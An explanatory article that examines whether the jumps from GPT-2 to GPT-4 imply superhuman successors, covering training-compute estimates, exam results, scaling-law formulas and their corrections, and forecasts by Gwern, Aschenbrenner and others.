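# Does the Progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Imply That the Next Language Models Will Be Superhuman in Ways We Cannot Specify?

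## What changed between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4?

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. OpenAI introduced them in 2019, 2020 and 2023. All three use the transformer, a type of neural network. Training each model took very roughly a hundred times more computation than training the one before, and each could do things its predecessor could not. When GPT-4 began passing professional exams, many people in and around the AI industry concluded that one or two more steps of that size would produce models that surpass humans, though they could not say in what ways.

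### How a language model learns

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens to choose from. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tried it on a passage about growing up in Athens that broke off after "I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Greek", as Marcus reported in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020). To write something longer, the program picks a token in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, express the probability of a whole text as the product of these single predictions:

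p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, and the upright bar means "given".

The model calculates these probabilities from the text so far and its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random, so the predictions are useless. The training program then goes through billions of tokens of real text. For each token, it checks how probable the model considered it given the text before it, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already shows which token comes next.

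If the model gave the true next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 2.3 when p is one tenth. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text, and lower is better. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 is the uncertainty of someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, an old benchmark collection of text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 36. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reports 20.5 for GPT-3, so the loss fell from roughly 3.6 to 3.0.

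Radford and colleagues reasoned that predicting the next word could teach a model to translate and answer questions because the web contains many incidental examples of both. People quote a French sentence and give the English for it, or write out a question and then its answer. To predict such passages well, a model has to do, in effect, what the writer did. Translation was a hard test because the team had filtered non-English pages out of the training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than some purpose-built systems that had learned without paired translations, though far worse than the best of them.

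Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining, and anything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. To turn such a model into an assistant, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. GPT-2 and GPT-3, as OpenAI first described them, had only been pretrained. GPT-4 had also been through RLHF, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

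### How much computation each model took

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

For GPT-3 anyone can redo the sum. An appendix by Brown and colleagues explains that making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters brings the total to three times that, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of text:

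6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The same calculation isn't possible for GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The available figures are outside estimates, mainly from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, notes that developers often do not report the necessary figures plainly. The table's compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from Epoch AI by way of *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a widely read essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he expected the progress to continue.

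| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented | February 2019 | May 2020 | March 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | undisclosed |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes, from 8 million web pages | 300 billion tokens, from web pages, books and Wikipedia | undisclosed amount of public and licensed data |
| Estimated training compute | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
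| Increase over the previous model | | about 75 times | about 27 to 133 times |

A later Epoch AI analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, narrows the estimate of GPT-4's training compute to "likely around 2e25 FLOP" (2 × 10²⁵), which would be 64 times GPT-3's.

GPT-2's size is public, but its training compute is uncertain because the GPT-2 paper does not give the number of passes over the 40 gigabytes of training data. In a discussion under the forecast *GPT-4 Predictions*, one side put the dataset at 15 billion tokens, while the other cited an Epoch AI guess of 3 billion tokens and a hundred passes. The Epoch AI guess implies 300 billion training tokens in total, the same as for GPT-3. By the six-operations rule, GPT-2 would then have taken about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 about 116 times as much. With half as many passes, the factor would be more than 200.

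"A hundred times" is therefore a round number for gaps of perhaps 30 to 200 times. It probably overstates the growth a little, because two steps of exactly 100 times would give 10,000, while Epoch AI's central figure for GPT-4 is 5,000 times the tabulated figure for GPT-2.

GPT-3 kept GPT-2's design almost intact. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly straightforward scaling up of the model, the dataset and the length of training. Less is known about what else changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 is also a transformer, but it came nearly three years later, accepts images as well as text, and benefited from better algorithms that OpenAI has not described.

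### What each model could do

GPT-2's most famous output is a news story about unicorns. Radford and colleagues supplied two sentences about scientists finding a herd in a remote Andean valley and hearing the animals speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the next nine paragraphs, inventing a biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who climbs a peak with companions and comments on the herd's dialect. The story was remarkably coherent for 2019, but it gave the unicorns a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. It was also the best of ten attempts, and OpenAI acknowledged choosing its samples by hand in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). About half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and its failures included descriptions of fires burning under water.

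GPT-2 could not count reliably. When Marcus described two trophies on a table and added another, it gave a total of five. It also counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. Its list of yearly gifts in *GPT-2*, a post on Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness, runs in order up to the 25th year and then skips the 26th and the 28th. GPT-2 also did poorly on more systematic tests. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences picked from the article at random, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly.

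GPT-3's novelty was few-shot learning. The user types a few worked examples of a task, then a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. For example, a dozen English sentences, each followed by its French translation, are enough to get it to translate another sentence. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this behavior as mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3 also improved on the kind of factual questions GPT-2 had done badly on, getting 29.9% right after seeing examples. It could correct clumsy English ("The patient was died") and use invented words. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other".

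Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell steeply as the numbers got longer. With examples in the prompt, it correctly answered all 2,000 two-digit problems, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorized answers do not explain these results. The team searched the training text for its 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating.

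GPT-3 already matched ordinary people on two tests. Readers asked to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It scored 65% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, while college applicants averaged 57%. But when asked to spell words backwards, it was right less than 1% of the time.

With GPT-4, exams written for humans became the measure of progress. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam to GPT-3.5, an improved descendant of GPT-3 that preceded GPT-4. It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would soon pass that part, which happened about three months later. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the whole exam, around the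 90th percentile of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th.

That leap from the bottom tenth to the top tenth became the most quoted evidence of how much one generation of models could improve, but GPT-4's percentile did not hold up well. A reanalysis by Eric Martínez, summarized in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. It placed at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys. The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4 outdid nine in ten would-be lawyers. It weakens the claim of a large jump less, because a stronger comparison group would also lower GPT-3.5's percentile, and the 85-point gap between the two models' scores remains.

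GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were uneven across the other exams in OpenAI's table. On the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th or higher. In Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, a college-level high school course, the score rose from 1, the lowest grade, to 4 out of 5. But both models got a 2 in AP English literature and the same middling score on the essays of the GRE, an exam for graduate school admission. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and it did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a math contest for tenth-graders.

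OpenAI found that GPT-4 did as well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions before RLHF as after it, so the ability came from pretraining, at least for those questions. A minority of the exam questions had appeared in the training text, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result.

### Three claims in one

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers after GPT-3. The participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had emerged merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. After GPT-4, that expectation led to the question of whether the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 implies that the next models will be superhuman in ways we cannot specify. Answering yes depends on three separate claims.

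The most modest prediction is that a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would do better than GPT-4. It also has the strongest evidence. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

A stronger claim than continued improvement is that the next hundredfold increase in compute would improve models as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did. Aschenbrenner made a version of this claim for two steps at once, forecasting "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized qualitative jump" by the end of 2027, driven by better algorithms as well as more compute. A successor that beat GPT-4 by only a few points on every test would confirm that improvement had continued but refute this stronger claim.

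Even another jump as large as the earlier ones would not necessarily produce superhuman abilities of an unforeseen kind. The next model could improve a great deal and still fall short of good human writers or programmers, because GPT-4 was weak in literature and competitive coding. Or it could surpass people just where we would expect from the 2023 exam table, for example with a perfect score on the bar exam, which would be easy to specify in advance.

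## How does the argument from past jumps to superhuman models run?

The argument took shape in May 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared and almost three years before GPT-4. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) admitted to having expected less of GPT-3, because results from several companies' models larger than GPT-2 had suggested that the returns to size were already shrinking. GPT-3 was ten times larger than those models, yet its loss fell about as far as formulas fitted to much smaller models had predicted. It had also developed few-shot learning, which nobody had designed into it.

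Gwern took this as support for the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger versions on varied data. On this view, sophisticated behavior will appear by itself because it is the easiest way to do well on many different problems. Gwern contrasted this with the view attributed to the rival laboratory DeepMind, that researchers would have to invent the parts of a general intelligence one by one.

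Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss to about 1.24. If halving the loss had brought so much, Gwern asked, "what capabilities would another ~30% improvement over GPT-3 gain?" Gwern answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody else who did.

The 50% fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is miscalculated, because GPT-2's 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was roughly 25%. The correction helps the argument a little, because the projected fall of 28% would then be similar to the previous one. But the projected fall would take a thousandfold increase in compute. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 20%.

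The argument also included the claim that we cannot specify the new abilities from the beginning. In a note added in December 2020, Gwern observed that almost no researcher would say on record which abilities a model of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, and that no one on record had correctly predicted the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern still expected larger training runs to produce new abilities but could not list them, though one guess was "Perhaps math?"

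### The enthusiast's four steps

The clearest statement of the case comes from someone who rejected it. The blogger nostalgebraist, or nost for short, set out what enthusiasts such as Gwern believed. As nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, presents it, the case has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and text. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
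2. Loss could fall very far, perhaps until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. Predicting text perfectly would take a large share of all human abilities. A model that could continue any textbook, or any debate among leading economists, would need much of what their authors know.
4. Each affordable increase in compute lowers the loss enough to make models noticeably smarter.

nost accepted everything except the claim about affordable increases. Without it, the rest describes a destination and leaves out the distance. Suppose that a perfect text predictor really would be as capable as a person. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, the next few models matter a great deal. If it takes a hundred orders of magnitude, no one will ever build the model that shows it. The abilities people care about might also lie in the very last sliver of loss, where the differences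 between models are too small to measure.

Computer scientists know of several procedures that would solve any problem in theory, but only on a computer larger than the universe. Gwern, too, had worried that text prediction might be another such procedure. That worry ended when GPT-3 worked at a cost of a few million dollars.

The fourth step rests on observation. Enthusiasts expect the next increase to make models smarter "because it already did", as nost summarizes their reply, meaning that GPT-3 is smarter than GPT-2. nost doubted even that GPT-3 was smarter, thinking that size mostly made existing strengths more reliable. Reasoning about perfect prediction cannot show how good the next model will be, so the past jumps are the only evidence in the argument that could.

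### Two versions after GPT-4

Forecasts grew bolder after GPT-4 brought another jump. In the first essay of his series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that it rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expected another two or three orders of magnitude from larger computers and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of five in total, a 100,000-fold rise. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for fixes such as tools and time to think, which let a model make better use of the abilities it has.

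Aschenbrenner used school levels to translate compute into ability. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, though he conceded that the comparison was highly imperfect. He concluded that another jump of the same size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs and the best experts in a field. That would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do his own job or that of an AI researcher. The scale stops at "expert", so it cannot describe what a model beyond that level could do.

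Aschenbrenner's forecast of another jump assumes a change in training method as well as a continuation of the past trend. He did not think more of the same training would be enough. Developers were running out of internet text, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall. He looked to the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. It first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He wrote that finding the equivalent of that second stage for language models would be the key to surpassing human intelligence.

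In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stages a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and the Believer makes the same argument. The Believer points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute and proposes to trust the trend for eight more. GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 after "just a 100x scaleup", and the world could afford to multiply GPT-4's compute by another 10,000 before the cost reached 1% of global economic output. With better algorithms and chips, the same money might buy a "GPT-8", a model as good as GPT-4 scaled up 100 million times. Millions of copies of GPT-8 would then work on building GPT-9.

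The Believer allows that GPT-8 could turn out only slightly better than GPT-4, but sees no reason to expect a hard limit exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. This argument shifts the burden of proof to the doubters. It is strong against anyone who thinks neural networks can never reason, but weaker against the Skeptic's practical objection that the text needed for such training runs does not exist. Patel gave 70% odds that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and 30% odds that the Skeptic was right.

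### "A GPT" as a unit of progress

The Believer uses "GPT-8" to mean a hypothetical model four steps beyond GPT-4, each like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forecasters were seriously using GPT version numbers in the same way. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues debated how soon AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had built a well-known forecast of how much compute such a system would need. She now preferred to ask how many jumps of half a version number, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it would take. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, doubted that as many as four orders of magnitude lay between GPT-4 and an automated AI engineer. Cotra replied that four orders of magnitude "is less than two GPTs".

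The unit caught on because anyone who had used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 had a sense of how big an improvement one GPT was, whereas most people have no such sense of an order of magnitude. It also covers everything that went into a new model. Cotra described each "half-GPT" as the product of hard work in many areas, including compute, engineering and post-training.

But a "GPT" is not a fixed unit. If four orders of magnitude are less than two GPTs, one GPT must be more than a hundredfold step, while Epoch AI's central estimate for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 64 times. Saying that human-level AI is "two GPTs away" also assumes that the next GPT will be as large an advance as the last, which is what the argument needs to show. When GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI checked this assumption by comparing the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It warned that there is no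 single objective measure of long-term progress.

The table converts several estimates into hundredfold steps beyond GPT-4, taking GPT-4's training compute as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures for Aschenbrenner and the Believer include gains from better algorithms.

| Who | What the model could do | Compute required | Steps beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Cotra and colleagues | Work as a remote AI engineer at ten times human speed | Less than 10,000 times GPT-4's | Fewer than 2 |
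| Gwern | Predict text as well as a person | 2.2 million times GPT-3's | About 2.3 |
| Ege Erdil, in Cotra and colleagues | Replace people in most or all economic tasks | More than 10³⁰ FLOP | More than 2.3 |
| Aschenbrenner | Do the work of an AI researcher | About 100,000 times GPT-4's | About 2.5 |
| The Believer, in Patel | Speed up AI research | Up to 100 million times GPT-4's | Up to 4 |
| The Skeptic, in Patel | Write a scientific paper | 10³⁵ FLOP | Nearly 5 |

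These are rough guesses about different achievements, but they vary widely. Five steps would take a million times as much compute as two. Gwern called the extrapolation to human-level prediction irresponsible, since it relied on a guess that GPT-3 made about twice the error a person would. The three forecasters in *AI Timelines* had all seen the same jumps, but their median estimates for when remote work would be automated were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

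### The argument, premise by premise

The different versions can be combined into a single argument, with a note on what supports each premise:

1. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew very roughly a hundredfold and ability grew a great deal. *The compute is calculated or estimated and the test scores are measured. That they add up to "a great deal" is a judgment.*
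2. Loss will keep falling as compute grows. *Measured up to GPT-4, extrapolated after that.*
3. Developers will be able to carry out one or two more hundredfold steps. *Extrapolated from budgets, chip production and the supply of text.*
4. The next steps will raise ability about as much as the earlier ones did. *Extrapolated from two cases, using an intuitive sense of how large the gains were.*
5. GPT-4 was close enough to human level for one or two more such gains to carry its successors past people. *Measured for certain exams, intuitive for ability in general.*
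6. Nobody foresaw which abilities the earlier steps would bring, so nobody can say which ones the next steps will bring. *A matter of record for the past, extrapolated to the future.*

Conclusion: one or two hundredfold steps beyond GPT-4, language models will be superhuman in ways we cannot specify.

The argument is weakest on the size of the next gain and the distance to human level. To estimate these, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, converts exam percentiles into standard deviations, which measure how far a score lies from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average beats about 84% of test takers. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by about half a standard deviation on the SAT, by 1.2 on the law school admission test, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE. If GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times more effective compute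 than GPT-3.5, the gain is around one standard deviation for every tenfold increase.

A rate like that makes it possible to calculate when a model would leave the human range and how far beyond it the model would go. The post calculates that a system starting near the level of the best AI researchers would end up about six standard deviations above the top of the human range after a millionfold rise in effective compute. But the rate comes from one pair of models and a few exams, along with some later models on coding and math contests. The post gives it "huge error bars", and its comparisons with brain size and Go programs suggest a rate two to six times higher. All the exam scores fall within the human range, so they cannot show whether the same rate applies beyond it.

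### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two different conclusions go by the same name. The weak one is that the next models will surprise people, and that some of the surprises will be abilities beyond human level. It requires only that models keep improving, that the improvements remain hard to predict, and that a few skills start out near the human level. All of this had already happened once, when GPT-3 beat the average college applicant on SAT analogies. The weak conclusion can be true even if the models are worse than people in most respects.

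The strong conclusion is that the next model will be broadly superhuman, or better than people at nearly every mental task. Its worst skills therefore matter as much as its best, and some weak skills, such as AP English literature, did not improve even from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

None of the writers discussed here concluded that the very next model would be superhuman across the board. Gwern answered "I don't know" and put human-level text prediction more than three steps of 100× each past GPT-3. Aschenbrenner's path to AGI required 100,000 times more effective compute, and he expected superintelligence only after AI had begun to automate AI research. Patel's Believer relied on GPT-8 to build its own successor. The claim that GPT-5 would be superhuman across the board leaves out the intermediate steps in these arguments.

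### How much two jumps can show

The argument is an induction from very little data. Three models give two jumps, and two jumps are consistent with gains that stay constant, grow or shrink. Under an old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has succeeded in all *n* independent trials and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Two large jumps out of two would make the chance of another one 3/4 and the chance of two more in a row 3/5, which are better than even but too low to say that the past jumps imply more.

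The data points are also hand-picked. People discuss GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 because each was a sensation, but progress looks less regular when other models are included. The models that made Gwern expect shrinking returns in 2020 came from other companies. In Patel's dialogue, the Skeptic mentions Google's Gemini Ultra, which by one estimate used almost five times GPT-4's compute and scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The Believer answers that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms. That may well be true, but it still means that a large increase in compute does not always bring a large gain. OpenAI also decides which of its models get a new number, so it could release a disappointing one under a more modest name.

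Defenders can reply that the trend rests on far more than three models. Aschenbrenner cites loss curves that he says hold over 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems followed a regular curve over six orders of magnitude. The loss curves are strong evidence that prediction keeps improving, but the evidence for abilities is weaker, partly because of how people find the trends. Aschenbrenner writes that it is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph", and a graph chosen because it came out straight is weaker evidence about the future than one chosen in advance. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which extends benchmark curves beyond GPT-3, describes its own most important predictions as "quite shaky" because they depend on extrapolating beyond the next hundredfold step.

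A better defense of the argument is that its prediction held up. In 2020, before GPT-4 existed, Gwern expected further scaling to produce new abilities. In 2021 nost expected future models to be useful but "banal", and no smarter in kind than GPT-2. GPT-4's exam results fit Gwern's forecast better. Other people who distrusted the trend also forecast badly. When researchers published MATH, a set of high school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them, and the researchers thought that simply making models bigger would be impractical. Aschenbrenner notes that the score reached 50% by mid-2022, above the range professional forecasters had given. Size was not the only cause, though, since Google's Minerva model reached 50% by attempting each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer.

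Another trend in the same series of models shows how the induction can fail. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew from 117 million to 175 billion, and GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion. Anyone extending that trend would have expected a far larger model by the end of 2024. Instead, Erdil (2024) reports in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models were by then about a tenth the size of GPT-4. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern had predicted that parameter counts would stop climbing, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token, because new research showed that existing models were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. Nothing in the earlier parameter counts suggested the reversal, but it could be partly predicted from an explanation of why size had helped.

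## How does a small fall in prediction error become a large change in ability?

Gwern's forecast that parameter counts would stop climbing was based on research into scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as developers add compute, parameters and training text. These formulas predict only the loss, and researchers have argued since 2020 about what a lower loss enables a model to do.

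### Two laws for the same curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a simple formula in each of three quantities, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

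L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the training compute, assuming that developers divide it optimally between a larger model and more training. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that fit each curve to the measurements. They depend on details such as how a program cuts text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls as N, D or C grows. Each equation is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting point.

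For a hundredfold step, the third formula gives:

100^−0.050 ≈ 0.79

With C₀ at roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, close to the 1.73 in Gwern's essay. A hundred times more compute would lower the loss to 1.40, a fall of about 21%.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss could not keep falling this way forever, because text contains some true randomness and no model can reach a loss of zero. They also found that their own formulas eventually contradict each other. Their method put most of any extra compute into larger models, so a hundredfold increase in compute meant 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. At some point the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allows for so little text. They estimated that this happens near 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is about three times GPT-3's compute,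 and even the top of the range is below the central estimate for GPT-4.

A new recipe postponed the problem. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, drew on more than 400 training runs and concluded that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. A hundredfold step would then mean ten times more parameters and ten times more text. The rule of thumb that came out of this work is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that includes a floor:

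L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra error from using a model with only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two errors, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

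More compute can remove only the last two terms. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and if developers split the compute in the best way, the removable loss is proportional to C^−αβ/(α+β), which works out at C^−0.154. For a hundredfold step:

100^−0.154 ≈ 0.49

So the removable part roughly halves.

Other researchers later corrected the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The published exponents had lost accuracy in rounding, and the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The original margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The new fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which leaves 44% of the removable loss after a hundredfold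 step. It also agrees with the 20-token rule, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated model sizes differed by up to 15% from a standard calculation, but that this barely changed the results.

The table applies all three formulas to a hundredfold step from GPT-3's compute.

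| | 2020 formula | 2022 formula | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with GPT-3's compute, well spent | 1.76 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| Loss with 100 times more | 1.40 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| Fall in total loss | 21% | 7% | 5% |
| Share of removable loss left | no floor | 49% | 44% |

The losses in different columns are not strictly comparable, because the training texts and tokens differ. Still, the first formula falls well below the floor in the other two, and a law without a floor must eventually overstate the gains. The remaining distance to the floor may be a better measure than the total fall, which looks tiny under the later formulas. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that this distance would be more meaningful near the floor, and that even a small reduction in it might bring a significant gain in quality.

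### Why the loss does not name an ability

We cannot use a 21% fall in loss, or a halving of the removable part, to predict which tasks the next model will manage, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1. The model has learned to add, but its average loss over all tokens has fallen by only about 0.0002. In the table above, a hundredfold step lowers the loss by at least 0.1, which is enough for hundreds of changes like this one, but we cannot predict from the formula which of them will happen.

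Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, show how much a small fall can matter. Gopher has 280 billion parameters. To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters, on four times as much text. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 7.75 to 7.16, which lowers the loss by 0.08, or 4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the Wikipedia test passages, so the fall in loss may overstate the improvement. But even if the fall is taken at face value, nobody could have predicted a gain of 7.6 points on MMLU from it alone.

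Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without indicating which technologies drive the growth.

### A task with fifty steps

Small gains in accuracy can also add up to large gains in what a model gets done, because many useful tasks consist of a long chain of steps that all have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

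0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a task takes 50 steps and every step must be right, a model with 90% accuracy per step finishes it about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about three times in five. Someone who looked only at finished work would see a useless model become a useful one, although it was already getting nine steps out of ten right.

A single hundredfold increase in compute would probably not produce that large a leap. The error per step, −ln p, has to fall from 0.105 to 0.010, or roughly tenfold. If each hundredfold increase halves this error, as the 2022 law predicts for the removable part of the average loss, going from 90% to 99% per step takes more than three such increases. Halving the error changes the success rate on the whole task to its square root, so the first increase raises that rate from 0.5% to 7%. The table continues the calculation and adds a shorter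 and a longer task.

| Hundredfold increases in compute | Accuracy per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 77% | 7% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 88% | 27% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 94% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 97% | 72% | 4% |

The same steady improvement looks gradual on the short task and abrupt on the medium one, and it doesn't show on the long task until the third increase. A forecaster who knew the accuracy per step and the number of steps could have calculated every entry in advance.

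In real tasks, a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely. The error on a particular skill also need not halve when the average error does.

### Are emergent abilities real?

By 2022, researchers had collected dozens of tasks on which models seemed to jump in this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. They gathered published results from five families of models and plotted scores against training compute. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3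 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

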